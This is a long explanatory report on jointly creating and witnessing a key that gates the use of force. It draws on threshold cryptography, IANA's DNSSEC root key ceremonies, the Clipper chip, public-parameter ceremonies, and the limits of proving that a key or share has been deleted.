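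Existing standards can be used to avoid this problem. The person who encrypts the software can split the data key with Shamir's scheme and encrypt each share with a different officeholder's ML-KEM key. This adds no new risk, because that person already has the data key. Any five officeholders can later decrypt their shares and send them securely to the person who opens the file, who then has the data key, as with threshold decryption. The drawback is that every new version of the software needs nine new shares, which the officeholders have to test.

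Two teams, Amber and Adamas, have proposed lattice encryption designed for a quorum to use. NIST lists both under encryption but not under key generation, so a buyer should ask who would create the key.

The data key is normally a key for AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. An AES key is easy to create jointly because it is just a string of random bits. If three people contribute 0110, 1011 and 0001, they can add the digits in each position without carrying and get 1100. To let a smaller quorum use the key, each person deals out shares of their own string.

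Threshold AES, which means using a shared AES key without reassembling it, is much harder than creating the key, because every 16-byte block of data takes many joint multiplications. In its call, NIST asks teams to time a single block and suggests 256 blocks (4 kilobytes) as a larger test. A gigabyte of control software contains more than 60 million blocks. Threshold AES is therefore better suited to a short start-up secret than to a whole program, and it does not protect unencrypted copies that the developers kept.

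Brandão and Peralta also warn that checking shares of an AES key can expose the key. AES-256 should withstand quantum computers, but if the holders publish elliptic-curve commitments to the key, someone with a quantum computer could later use them to work out the key. An inspector who archives the record of the key's creation would be preserving those commitments.

### What NIST has and has not approved

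NIST's January 2026 call has a category for jointly creating the keys that its standards use. It covers elliptic-curve, RSA, lattice, and hash-based signature keys, as well as secret random strings such as AES keys. Any key a protocol creates must work in place of an ordinary one, and the submitting team must prove that the protocol withstands participants who cheat.

By October 2026 NIST had listed 60 previews, 11 of them in this category. Quorus, Mithril and TALUS propose ways to create ML-DSA keys jointly and sign with them. TORTL is the only preview devoted entirely to key generation and covers both elliptic-curve and lattice keys. The TORTL, Mithril and TALUS teams indicated that patents or patent applications may apply.

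A preview is a talk and a plan with at most six pages of main text, which teams must present before they can submit a complete package with a specification, working code and test results. NIST originally set the package deadline for 19 October 2026, but later said it would confirm the deadlines only after the third round of talks. Those talks ended on 13 October, and the project page lists no new date. After the packages arrive, NIST plans a period of public analysis and a first report in about 2027, which may recommend further work but will not itself create a standard.

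Even a finished standard might not settle which algorithm American weapons should use, because this part of NIST's work does not cover national security information. A police force could follow the standard more directly.

The table compares the main options for the nine officeholders. RSA combines the disadvantages of the others, since the holders have to search for two secret primes without seeing the candidates, and a quantum computer would break the key. Hash-based signatures rely on well-understood hash functions, but Brandão and Peralta do not expect there to be an efficient way for a general quorum to produce them.

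| Key type | Ease of joint creation | Resists quantum computers | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete-log, including elliptic curves | Easy, because contributions add up | No | Protocols since 1991 and software in use, but no official standard for joint creation |
| RSA | Hard, because the primes must stay hidden | No | Ordinary use is standard; joint creation is within the scope of NIST's call |
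| ML-DSA, one shared key | Harder, and the Quorus method needs n to be at least 2k − 1 | Yes | Ordinary use is standard; joint creation is at the preview stage, with published attacks on earlier versions of TALUS |
| ML-DSA, nine separate keys | Not needed | Yes | Uses the existing standard, for signing gates only |
| Hash-based signatures | Hard, because the holders must hash secrets jointly | Yes | Ordinary use is standard; signing by quorum is at the preview stage |
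| ML-KEM, one shared key | Similar to ML-DSA, but joint decryption is impractical | Yes | Ordinary use is standard |
| Lattice encryption designed for quorums | Depends on the design | Intended to | Preview stage |
| AES-256 | Easy, because any random string will do | Yes, unless elliptic-curve commitments expose the key | Ordinary use is standard; threshold use is slow and at the preview stage |

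## Witnessing the creation of a key

The finished shares look the same whether or not there was a dealer, so anyone who was not in the room has to rely on the record and the witnesses. A key ceremony, the scripted, witnessed and recorded creation or use of an important key, gives outsiders reason to believe them.

The best-documented ceremonies protect the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn names such as example.org into numeric addresses. Signatures let a computer check that an address is genuine. Each level of the directory authenticates the level below, and a single private key, the root key signing key (KSK), authenticates the top level. The IANA staff at ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, look after this key. About four times a year, they use it to sign the keys that the company Verisign uses for everyday signing.

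The arrangement resembles a signing gate, because computers worldwide store the public key and trust whatever the private key has signed. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, staff created the newest key, KSK-2024, at ceremony 53-2 on 26 April 2024. It was due to replace its predecessor in October 2026.

### How IANA creates a root key

Kolkman (2017), in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*, describes seven layers of protection at the site in Culpeper, Virginia, where he was one of the keyholders. They run from the guarded building through gates, a locked room and a cage to the safes and the deposit boxes inside them. One safe contains the HSMs, and the other contains the smart cards that activate them, locked in boxes that each need two physical keys.

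IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access among several roles and forbids anyone from being alone in the ceremony room or the cage.

| Role | What the person does | Minimum number needed to create a key |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Runs the script and has one of the two keys to every deposit box | 1 |
| Internal witness | Watches and attests that the ceremony followed the procedure | 2 |
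| Safe controller | Knows the combination of one safe | 2, one for each safe |
| Crypto officer | Has the other key to a box of smart cards | 3 of the site's 7 |
| System administrator | Fixes equipment that fails | 1 |
| Recovery shareholder | Keeps a share of the key that protects the backups, usually in a bank | None of the 7 |

The crypto officers and recovery shareholders come from the internet's technical community and are not affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. Outside witnesses and auditors may also attend, with an escort.

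KSK-2024 needed a larger gathering because IANA was also introducing new HSMs. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* planned for all seven of the site's crypto officers and all seven recovery shareholders to attend in person. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024) records that staff had replaced two of the shareholders and reissued the whole group's cards the day before.

Staff next check the equipment. When a new HSM arrives, they compare its serial number and the number on its tamper-evident bag with details the manufacturer sent separately. At later ceremonies, they compare the numbers with their own records. In the *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2018) from Packet Clearing House, another DNS operator, the administrator reads each number aloud while a witness checks it against the last ceremony's record.

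A laptop that boots from a read-only disc sends the HSM its instructions. IANA publishes an image of the disc with its hash so that anyone can check whether a copy is identical. Kolkman took one of the two discs that IANA retired at ceremony 29 and calculated its hash on his own computer. It matched both the published hash and the one on record from an earlier ceremony. If he had run the check from the disc itself, doctored software could have displayed the expected hash. He said he had not reviewed the code.

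Everyone then follows a script, and the witnesses initial each step and write down the time. If something unplanned happens, the administrator decides what to do after consulting the internal witness, and the record must note the exception. Some exceptions are trivial. The only one Kolkman (2016) reported in *25th DNS Root Key Ceremony* was that a different administrator had run the event. Exceptions are also common. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America, called ceremony 57 in April 2025 the first in two years without one.

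Under IANA's procedure, the creation of the key takes six steps:

1. The crypto officers' cards activate the HSM.
2. The HSM generates the key.
3. The administrator announces the key's fingerprint, a hash of the public key, to the witnesses.
4. The administrator exports the public key.
5. The HSM makes two encrypted backups for each of IANA's two sites.
6. The administrator deactivates the HSM.

Staff then copy the key from a backup to the other HSMs at the site. They seal the devices and cards in signed bags and return them to the safes before anyone may leave.

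The backups for the second site have to cross the country. Couriers initial the sealed packages and check the bags on arrival. If they lose track of a backup on the way, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires IANA to treat the key as compromised and never put it into use. KSK-2024 reached the second site, in El Segundo, California, on 17 July 2024.

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 54* (2024), the public record of that import, includes the script with the witnesses' annotations, footage from three cameras, logs from the laptop and an HSM, and the laptop's software. The acceptance test of the new devices has its own script and footage. Eleven days after the key was created, Foley (2024) announced the release of the record of its creation in *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 53-1 & 53-2 Materials*. People who could not attend can use these records to look for a skipped step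 or a broken seal.

### The device is still a dealer

Cameras do not show how the HSM chose the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025) describes a program that has the HSM generate a key and return the public key's fingerprint and a short identifying number. The fingerprint would look just as random if the manufacturer could predict the key, and it would be the same if the HSM had stored a second copy somewhere.

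The published software runs on the laptop, which never holds the private key. The HSM holds the key, but its internal software is not among the published files. The laptop also communicates with the HSM through a library that the manufacturer supplies.

Certification by an independent laboratory gives some assurance about the design but less about a particular device, because witnesses cannot tell whether its circuits match the ones the laboratory tested. The model that generated KSK-2024, the Thales Luna USB HSM 7, was still under review in February 2024. Given the vendor's reputation, IANA considered it a low risk to create the key anyway, assuming the model would be certified before the key came into use.

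A ceremony with a single HSM therefore replaces the human dealer with a machine. This improves on the ministry technician, who could have copied a file. The remaining risk is probably acceptable for the DNS, because someone with a stolen root key would still have to get false answers to the victims' computers. But an HSM manufacturer that kept a copy of a force-gating key could sign a valid order.

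The ceremony's other weakness is that each site keeps everything needed to activate its HSMs and use the key in one building, as IANA's policy requires. The policy also sets the same PIN, 11223344, for all the smart cards. Foley (2024) reports in *KSK Ceremony 52 Debrief Notes* that when a participant asked what use such a PIN was, the staff replied that they relied on physical rather than logical security. Intruders who took over the building and broke open both safes and three deposit boxes would have a working quorum without any crypto officer's consent. IANA has scripts for forcing open a safe or a box, in case someone loses a combination or a key.

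When a key gates the use of force, the people best able to take over a building may be the ones the key is meant to restrain. The nine officeholders can meet in one room to create the key, but their devices should afterward be kept at nine separate institutions.

ICANN also accepted a lower grade of tamper protection when it changed HSMs. The old model had a battery, so it could detect an intrusion and erase the key even when switched off. ICANN reasoned that it would respond to a break-in the same way with either model. That reasoning suits a key that its owner can replace after a theft. A state might prefer the higher grade for a key that gates the use of force, since a thief could use the key before anyone had time to replace it.

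### KSK-2023 and the problem of moving a key

IANA had created another key a year earlier and never used it. In April 2023 it learned that the manufacturer of the Keyper PLUS, the HSM it used, would stop making it and offer no successor. Staff generated KSK-2023 on Keypers on 27 April anyway and imported it at the second site in July. But a Keyper cannot export a private key in a form that another company's HSM can import, so IANA could use the key only as long as it had working Keypers.

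IANA had enough spare Keypers to last many years, but expected the manufacturer's support to end. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that the key would have outlived the supported life of its hardware. IANA therefore bought HSMs from another company, created KSK-2024 on them and scheduled the earlier, unused key for destruction in 2027. Changing a public key stored on computers all over the world is slow, and ICANN planned for two and a half years between the new key's creation and its first use. A state with locks in thousands of machines would face a similar delay.

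Being able to move the key to another company's HSM would have avoided all this, but whoever controlled the transfer could have sent a second copy to an HSM of their own. The Keyper exported encrypted backups that only another Keyper with the right master key could read. The Luna similarly copies keys only to other Luna devices that share a secret called the domain key. Both designs keep the copies within one manufacturer's products, which helps an inspector count them. At the California site alone, IANA introduced two working HSMs and two backup devices for KSK-2024, and its *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) records the arrival of a third backup device.

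ICANN resolved the conflict by giving up on moving keys. If a better HSM becomes available, ICANN plans to create a new key on it and phase out the old one. It is scheduled to create the next key, KSK-2027, on 30 April 2027.

Joint creation makes it easier for the officeholders to replace their devices if a manufacturer closes. Those who use its devices can move their shares to new ones, as they would for any repair, without changing the public key in the locks. If the old devices don't allow their shares to be exported, the nine can jointly create new shares of the same key. But five old shares could still rebuild the key, so the retired devices stay on the inspector's list until someone destroys them.

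### The Clipper chip: two secret inputs and one computer

In 1993 the US government proposed a ceremony with two contributors. It wanted telephone manufacturers to use the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls but let the police decrypt them with a court order. Each chip had its own secret key, and two agencies would each keep half of it. The programme needed public trust, so an FBI briefing that the bureau's director sent to the National Security Council said the procedure had to be flawless and also "create a strong perception that it is faultless" (Sessions, 1993).

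Denning (1993) described the plan in *The Clipper Chip*. An agent from each of the two agencies would enter a vault at the company that programmed the chips and type a secret 80-bit number (S₁ for one agency, S₂ for the other) into the same laptop. The laptop would pad a chip's serial number to 64 bits, encrypt it with S₁, decrypt the result with S₂ and encrypt that with S₁ again. Doing this three times with different padding would give 192 bits. The first 80 would become one agency's half of the key and the next 80 the other's. Adding the halves in binary without carrying would give the chip's key.

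Neither agent could predict a key from one secret number, so each was protected against the other. But the laptop had both numbers, both halves of each key and the finished keys, which it wrote to a third disk for programming the chips. A copy of S₁ and S₂ would have taken only 20 bytes. Anyone who had that copy and knew the cipher could have recalculated the key of each of the session's 300 or so chips from its serial number. Bellovin later asked about the same shortcut in login tokens. Denning wrote that officials might destroy the laptop after the session as a precaution.

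The procedure had changed by the time the system was running. *Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) describes a workstation that mixed the agencies' secret numbers with additional random input, so those numbers alone were no longer enough to recalculate the keys. Officers from both agencies still had to attend, and they were not allowed to program the chips themselves. The workstation still produced every key whole. Denning had reviewed the system for the government and Smid managed the programme, so both knew the safeguards well, but they did not assess how effective those safeguards were. According to Crypto Museum, only one product ever used the chip.

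Clipper's agents supplied secret inputs, as the officeholders do in Pedersen's protocol, but they all entered theirs into one machine. An inspector who hears that several parties "contributed to the key" should ask where the contributions were combined.

### Ceremonies where one honest participant is enough

The cryptocurrency Zcash and the blockchain Ethereum have both held ceremonies with a much stronger guarantee. Their software uses public numbers to check short mathematical proofs. Making these numbers requires a secret, and anyone who learned it could forge proofs. In Zcash, forged proofs could have been used to create counterfeit coins. Six people took part in the first Zcash ceremony, in 2016, and Ethereum's 2023 ceremony collected more than 140,000 contributions.

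In a simplified version, the participants take turns. Working modulo 23 as before, participant 1 picks 3 and publishes 2^3 = 8. Participant 2 picks 5 and raises 8 to the fifth power, which gives 16. Participant 3 picks 2 and squares 16, which gives 3. The secret, which nobody calculates, is the product of the three exponents, 3 × 5 × 2 = 30, or 8 modulo 11, and 2^8 is also 3. Each participant also has to prove that they built on the previous result, because someone who replaced it with a power of 2 that they chose themselves would know the whole secret.

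Suppose participants 1 and 2 conspire and keep their numbers. They know that the secret is participant 3's number times 15, which is the same as times 4 modulo 11. If participant 3 chose that number at random and then deleted it, all ten nonzero secrets remain equally likely. Ethereum's secret is therefore safe if at least one contributor was honest, used a sound computer and deleted their input.

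This works because nobody needs the secret again. Each participant can destroy their part as soon as their turn ends, and the public numbers remain useful. But a force-gating key has to stay usable for years, so at least five officeholders must keep working shares. If the judge destroys hers, any five of the other eight can still pool theirs. The key stays secret only if at least five of the nine protect their shares for as long as the locks accept it.

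Adding participants makes a parameter ceremony safer, because each extra person is another chance that somebody is honest. But it makes a shared key with a quorum of five less secure, because each extra shareholder creates more groups that could conspire. Nine holders form 126 groups of five, while a hundred would form more than 75 million. A 9-of-9 key would stay secret with one honest holder, but one holder's death could leave the system permanently locked.

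### A ceremony for the nine officeholders

A ceremony for the nine officeholders could borrow IANA's script, seals and public record, but replace the single HSM with nine devices that run Pedersen's protocol. Off-the-shelf HSMs usually create whole keys by themselves, so the state would probably have to commission devices or software for the purpose.

The number of manufacturers affects security as much as the number of officeholders. With k = 5, a dishonest supplier needs access to five shares.

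| Manufacturers | Devices from each | Most shares one manufacturer could get | Most shares two could get together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The software needs the same treatment, and it has to be planned together with the hardware. Suppose three manufacturers each supply three devices, three teams each write the program for three of them, and every officeholder gets a different combination of manufacturer and team. A manufacturer and a software team could then reach five shares between them, since they would have one device in common and two others each. It is safer to use five manufacturers and have a different team write the program for each one's devices. No two of these ten suppliers could then reach more than four shares. The inspector should also check the components inside the devices, since rival manufacturers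 may buy the same processor or random number generator.

The preparations would take months:

- The teams write their programs from one public specification and publish the source code. Two other groups turn each program's source code into a disc image and compare hashes, to show that the disc matches the code.
- The programs practise together, and testers feed them the faulty messages from the inspector's checklist. Separate teams can make the same mistake, as ten codebases did when they accepted polynomials of the wrong length.
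- The state buys three devices for each officeholder. The officeholders draw lots for the one they will use, and a laboratory takes the other two apart. If someone tampered with one device in each set of three, the chance that five officeholders all draw the bad one is 1 in 243.

On the day, each officeholder sits in a screened booth with a device that has no radio or network connection. Cameras film the doors, the seals and a central table, but not the booths' interiors, where they might record a secret. The ceremony then runs as follows:

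1. Each officeholder rolls a die a hundred times, perhaps ten dice at a time, and types in the results. There are more possible sequences than there are 256-bit keys. The device calculates the officeholder's polynomial from the rolls and prints a seal on the five commitments.
2. Each officeholder does this four times, so there are four seals from every booth on the table.
3. Lots decide separately for each officeholder which seal to keep. The officeholder reveals the rolls behind the other three, and another team's software recalculates those seals.
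4. When all nine remaining seals are on record, everyone opens them by publishing the commitments with the proofs of knowledge.
5. The devices print the subshares with their senders' signatures, and the officeholders hand them over in 72 sealed envelopes. Each recipient scans eight, checks them and shreds them.
6. Each device displays the public key and a hash of the full record, and the officeholders compare them aloud.
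7. Two test signatures cover all nine shares.
8. The officeholders seal their devices and take them back to their institutions. The inspector publishes the record.

The dice guard against a manufacturer or programmer who wants to know the contributions in advance. A device that ignored the rolls and used a predictable number would go undetected only if the lots picked that attempt, a 1 in 4 chance. The chance that five such devices would all go undetected is 1 in 1,024. The test can't detect a device that uses the rolls correctly but leaks the share later, so the limit on each supplier's devices still matters.

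Envelopes are slower than encrypted messages, but the ceremony happens only once. If the public record contained encrypted subshares, someone who broke the encryption years later could work out the shares.

For the comparison in step 6, the officeholders could copy Verisign's method of reading a hash aloud as a list of words, because people notice a wrong word more easily than a wrong digit. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* explains that a Verisign representative reads out the words, which in one case began with "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk", while the others compare them with the list on the screen.

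Unlike IANA, the officeholders need no backup of the whole key, because the quorum allows for lost shares. IANA's rule lets a single administrator decide whether to continue after something goes wrong. The officeholders should change it so that any one of them can stop the run.

### What each witness could truthfully sign

Kolkman's attestations are a good model because they separate what he saw, what he checked himself and what he did not examine. An official who signs that "the key is secure" claims more than anyone in the room can know. Witnesses also cannot vouch that no copy exists, because nobody can prove that a device has deleted everything it once stored.

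Each statement should name the devices and software versions it covers and list any exceptions. Witnesses also need the right to refuse to sign. If an officeholder or the inspector refuses, nobody should load the public key into a lock until someone has investigated why.

| Witness | Could truthfully sign | Could not vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Officeholder | "I rolled the dice alone, my device accepted all eight subshares, and I have not knowingly let anyone copy my share." | What the device did with the share internally |
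| Hardware examiner | "The serial numbers and seals matched the manufacturers' lists. We took apart 18 devices and found no departure from the designs." | The insides of the nine devices in use |
| Software builder | "I built this disc image from the published source code and got the published hash." | Whether the code is sound |
| Code reviewer | "I read this version and found no way for it to reveal a share." | Flaws the reviewer missed, or faults in the hardware |
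| Ceremony administrator | "The steps took place in this order, with these exceptions." | What happened inside the booths |
| Keeper of the recordings | "The cameras ran without a break between these times, and these are the original files." | Anything out of view, or before and after the recording |
| Inspector | "I recalculated the public key from the 45 commitments, and the two test signatures were valid." | Whether five of the devices leaked their shares |

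## Whether anyone can prove there is no hidden copy

Suppose the inspector asks the ministry technician to prove that no copy of the officeholders' old key remains. The technician hands over the computer that created the key, wipes its disk while the inspector watches, and swears to having kept no copy. The inspector would see the same things if the technician also had the key on a memory card at home.

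### Why a dishonest deleter can pass the same tests as an honest one

The problem does not come from a badly designed test. It affects every test that relies on the technician's answers, for the following reasons:

1. At some point the technician had the whole key as ordinary data, meaning a string of digits.
2. Anyone can copy ordinary data exactly, and copying leaves the original unchanged.
3. The technician had somewhere to put a copy that the inspector cannot examine.
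4. A technician who has hidden a copy still has the original, and can do with it whatever an honest technician would do. That includes erasing it and answering every question about the erasure.
5. The inspector therefore receives the same messages in both cases. If an honest technician passes the test 99 times in 100, so does a dishonest one.

Surprise questions do not help, because the dishonest technician can answer them by following the honest method. A stricter test does not help either, because it would fail honest technicians as often as dishonest ones.

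Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare encrypted data to a locked safe. Someone who returns a safe without ever having had the key can no longer get at its contents. But someone who returns a digital file may have kept a copy, which is as useful as the original once the decryption key is revealed. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) states that a deletion certificate for ordinary data can show at most that whoever issued it deleted one copy.

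An inspector can still prove that a copy exists by finding the memory card that holds it, but searching the desk and finding nothing shows only that no copy is in the desk.

Several techniques nevertheless seem to offer proof of deletion. Each makes one of the first three steps false, and the inspector then has to ask what guarantees that the step is false.

### Making sure that nobody ever had the key

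In distributed key generation, the officeholders create the key jointly, so no technician ever has a copy to delete. This holds as long as no more than four of the nine officeholders cheat while generating the key or use devices that leak.

But each of the nine officeholders has a share, which is ordinary data, so the same argument applies to each share. Officeholder 1 cannot prove that no copy of his share has gone to officeholder 2. If five of them pool their shares, they can rebuild the key without changing the shares. Their parts of later signatures will still match the public values, and a fresh test will still succeed.

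The officeholders cannot prove that they have not pooled their shares to rebuild the key. Changing the shares every year does not stop a group that has already done so from using the key, because the key itself stays the same. Joint creation is still a large improvement, because making a hidden copy now takes five conspirators or five compromised devices, instead of one technician.

### Filling a device's memory so that nothing else fits

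When an officeholder leaves and hands in her device, the inspector may want to confirm that it no longer holds her share. A proof of secure erasure addresses the third step. The inspector's computer has the device fill its memory with random data, then checks that the data is there. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that has stored all of it has no room left for a copy of the share.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces the idea to a 2010 protocol by Perito and Tsudik. The inspector's computer sends a random message as large as the device's memory. The device has to return a hash of the message that also depends on a secret, which is the last part of the message. It cannot start calculating the hash until that part arrives, so it has to store everything that came before.

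A device with a radio can cheat by forwarding the message to an accomplice, who does the calculation and sends back the answer. For years designers dealt with this by assuming that the device was isolated, which in practice means jamming its signals or blocking them with a metal enclosure. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) uses timing instead. After the device has filled its memory, the inspector's computer asks for randomly chosen blocks of the data and times each reply. An accomplice farther away than the device cannot supply a missing block in time.

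A hidden copy of a force-gating key is hard to rule out because keys are so short. Gil-Pons and his co-authors chose 71 timed questions to guarantee that the device has erased 90% of the memory, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. A device that had kept only nine-tenths of the blocks would answer all 71 correctly about once in 1,800 attempts, which is within that limit. But the remaining tenth of an 8-kilobyte memory is 819 bytes, enough for 25 keys of 32 bytes each. If the memory consisted of 256 blocks and the device used just one of them to keep a key, detecting this with the same confidence would take about 1,765 questions.

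Other protocols erase all of the memory they target, but the device must be isolated. Gil-Pons and colleagues tested both kinds on three small microcontrollers, with a laptop a metre away as the inspector. With the fastest hash function on each device, the only protocol with both full erasure and a formal security proof took 2 to 10 seconds, and the timed protocols took 7 to 31 seconds. These tests measured speed and erased only 2 to 8 kilobytes, on devices with 138 to 440 kilobytes in total. Erasing more of the working memory could have overwritten the running program. A cheat who wrote a more compact version of that program might also hide a key in the bytes saved.

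The work in the proven full-erasure protocol grows with the square of the memory, and a laptop with 8 gigabytes has a million times as much memory as the largest block in the tests. A state that wants this kind of evidence should therefore give its officeholders devices with little memory. The inspector has to know how much memory a device has, because the test would miss an undeclared second chip.

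Bursuc and colleagues developed their protocols to remove malicious software from cheap devices, and do not claim that the protocols stop a laboratory from finding physical traces of old data. Erasing the device also does not rule out a copy that left it earlier. The inspector needs records showing that the device has been under seal, or in supervised use, since the share arrived. With those records, an erasure test in a shielded room is good evidence that the retired device no longer has the share.

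### Trusting the maker of a device that will not export its share

Joint creation denies the first step for the key, and a device that never lets officeholders read their own shares denies it for the shares. A secure enclave can do this, because even the owner of the computer is not supposed to be able to see inside it. Attestation is the procedure by which an outsider checks which program the enclave runs:

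1. The processor's maker installs a secret signing key in it.
2. The enclave loads a program that takes part in the joint creation of the key, keeps the resulting share and has no command for exporting it.
3. The processor signs a hash of the program together with the public value of the share.
4. The inspector verifies the signature with the maker's public key, and compares the hash with that of the program the reviewers read.

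If everything works as intended, the share has never been anywhere an officeholder could copy it. The share has to be generated inside the enclave, because attestation does not show where a share was before it entered.

The signature, however, can be trusted only if the key that produces it has stayed secret. *Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, notes that researchers have found several serious vulnerabilities in SGX, Intel's widely used enclave, and that Intel later patched them. It adds that someone who breaks an enclave can produce fake attestations. Such a person could run the program on an ordinary laptop, copy the share, and still give the inspector a certificate that verifies. So could a maker that kept a record of the signing keys it installed. A patch does not rule out a hidden copy of a share that has been in the enclave for years, because someone may have used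 the flaw before the maker knew about it.

Attestation replaces trust in the officeholder with trust in the maker and in the people who reviewed the program. That can be an improvement if the devices come from different makers. Under the earlier plan with five manufacturers, a maker that forged attestations could affect at most two shares. If all nine devices contained the same company's processor, one flaw could expose all nine shares while every certificate remained valid.

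### Using quantum states that nobody can copy

The second step, that anyone can copy the data, does not hold under quantum certified deletion. A photon can carry a bit under either of two settings, and the receiver must measure it with the same setting to read the bit. The wrong setting gives a random result and destroys the original bit. Physics also rules out copying a photon in an unknown state, so the receiver cannot make duplicates and try both settings.

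Broadbent and Islam turned this into an encryption scheme. The sender uses one setting for photons that carry the message and the other for photons that serve as a check, mixes them at random and keeps the list of settings secret. A run with six photons might look like this:

| Photon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's setting | message | check | message | check | check | message |
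| Bit sent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result if the receiver uses the check setting throughout | random | 0 | random | 1 | 1 | random |
| Result if the receiver uses the message setting throughout | 1 | random | 0 | random | random | 1 |

To delete the message, the receiver measures all six photons with the check setting and sends the results back. The sender accepts the deletion if the results for photons 2, 4 and 5 are 0, 1 and 1. The measurement has also destroyed the bits in photons 1, 3 and 6, so nobody can recover the message, even if someone later publishes the list of settings.

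A receiver who had measured every photon with the message setting would have to guess the three check bits, and would succeed one time in eight. With a hundred check photons, the chance is less than one in 10³⁰. A receiver might instead measure just one photon with the message setting, hoping to learn one bit without spoiling a check. The sender makes this useless by hashing the message photons' bits together and masking the real message with the result, so that knowing a few bits reveals almost nothing about the message.

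*High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023) reports the first experimental demonstration of certified deletion, using photons that carried bits in the twist of the light. The error rate was 0.96%, well under the 11% at which the guarantee fails. Versions with four or eight possible values per photon had higher error rates, 2.4% and 7.2%, but can also tolerate more errors. Because no practical quantum memory existed yet, the receiver could not store the photons and had to decide on arrival whether to read or delete them. The experiment therefore demonstrated deletion of a message in transit, not of stored data.

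#### Why the certificate has to come before the key

The guarantee covers only a message that the receiver has not yet been able to read. Broadbent and Islam explain in a footnote that a receiver who has both the photons and the list of settings could extract the message without disturbing the photons, then produce a perfect certificate. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) also warns that a dishonest receiver can steal the secret and still generate a legitimate certificate.

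This rules out the most obvious use. Suppose the state sends each officeholder a share encoded in photons. The officeholder has to read the share and load it into a device to use it in the signing methods described earlier. The share is then ordinary data, so the second step is true again, and no later certificate can show that the officeholder has forgotten it.

Secure key leasing tries to avoid this by keeping the key in quantum form while the borrower uses it. The borrower gets a quantum state that combines two ordinary decryption keys, either of which would open the message. A quantum computer can decrypt with this state without reducing it to one key. To return the key, the borrower measures the state in a way that destroys both keys and gives a result the lender can check. *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (2025) explains that if the lender accepts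 the result, the borrower can no longer perform the task that needs the key. *A Simple Framework for Secure Key Leasing* (2024) extends the method to signing keys, which the borrower can use with almost no change to the quantum state.

Noise degrades real quantum states, so even an honest borrower will return some wrong results. Xu and Takeuchi (2026), in *Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption*, show how tolerating these errors carelessly makes the scheme insecure. Suppose the lender divides the key into a hundred pieces, encrypts the same one-bit message under every piece, and forgives one wrong answer. The borrower can destroy 99 pieces, keep the last one and make up its result. The lender will accept this, and the borrower can still read every new message with the piece it kept. Xu and Takeuchi instead spread the message across the pieces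 with an error-correcting code, chosen so that the few pieces a cheat could keep are not enough to read it. Their design is theoretical, with a security proof, and they write that errors have so far kept key leasing from being practical.

With better hardware, a state might lend each officeholder a share for one term and get a certificate at the end. But the lender prepares the key and can keep an ordinary description of it, and the certificate covers only the borrower's copy. The lender is therefore in the same position as a trusted dealer.

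*Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) removes the need for quantum equipment on one side. Someone with an ordinary computer can send encrypted data to a quantum server, check from time to time whether anyone has stolen it, and retrieve it while making the server delete it. Security rests on the same kind of hard lattice problem as ML-DSA. A state with a decryption gate could one day use this to have its encrypted control software deleted from a server before the key leaks. The data would have to remain in quantum form throughout, and the certificate would not show whether the programmers' unencrypted copies had been deleted.

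### Proving that one person can use a key freely

Research on "complete knowledge" addresses a different question from the inspector's, though the two may sound alike. An ordinary proof of knowledge, such as a signature, shows that somebody can compute with a key, but not that any one person can do so freely. The key might be in an enclave that restricts what its owner may sign, or several people might hold shares of it.

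Kelkar and colleagues give the example of a voter, Alice, who creates her voting key in an enclave that will sign only ballots that vote for Bob. She can then sell her vote, because the buyer knows she cannot vote for anyone else. A proof of complete knowledge prevents the sale by showing that Alice can access the key itself and so vote as she likes.

In one version, a special enclave program gives Alice the key whenever she asks, and attests that it does. The other uses a chip made for mining Bitcoin. Roughly, the prover calculates many answers of the form used in a Schnorr signature,

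z = r + c·s,

with the same r and different values of c, and hashes each of them until a hash with a rare pattern turns up. There is a time limit, so the prover needs the mining chip's speed. Any two of these answers give away the key. If s is 6 and r is 4, then modulo 11 the answer for c = 1 is 10 and the answer for c = 2 is 5. Subtracting the first from the second gives −5, which is 6. Mining chips accept only unencrypted input, so Alice can read the answers on their way to the chip and work out her key, even if an enclave produced them.

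Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej (2023) called a related idea "individual cryptography". An algorithm is individual if, however a group runs it, at least one member must learn all the secrets it uses. Both lines of work assume that a group can jointly compute only a limited number of hashes while keeping the inputs hidden from its members, because computing them this way is far slower than computing them normally.

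This is harder to guarantee than it seemed because real hash functions process a long input in stages. In *On the Pitfalls of Modeling Individual Knowledge*, Ciszewski, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) point out that a group can exploit the intermediate results, and may be able to compute only the stages that involve the secret jointly and the rest in the open. The researchers demonstrated practical attacks on Kelkar and colleagues' scheme and proposed modified versions whose security has not yet been fully analysed.

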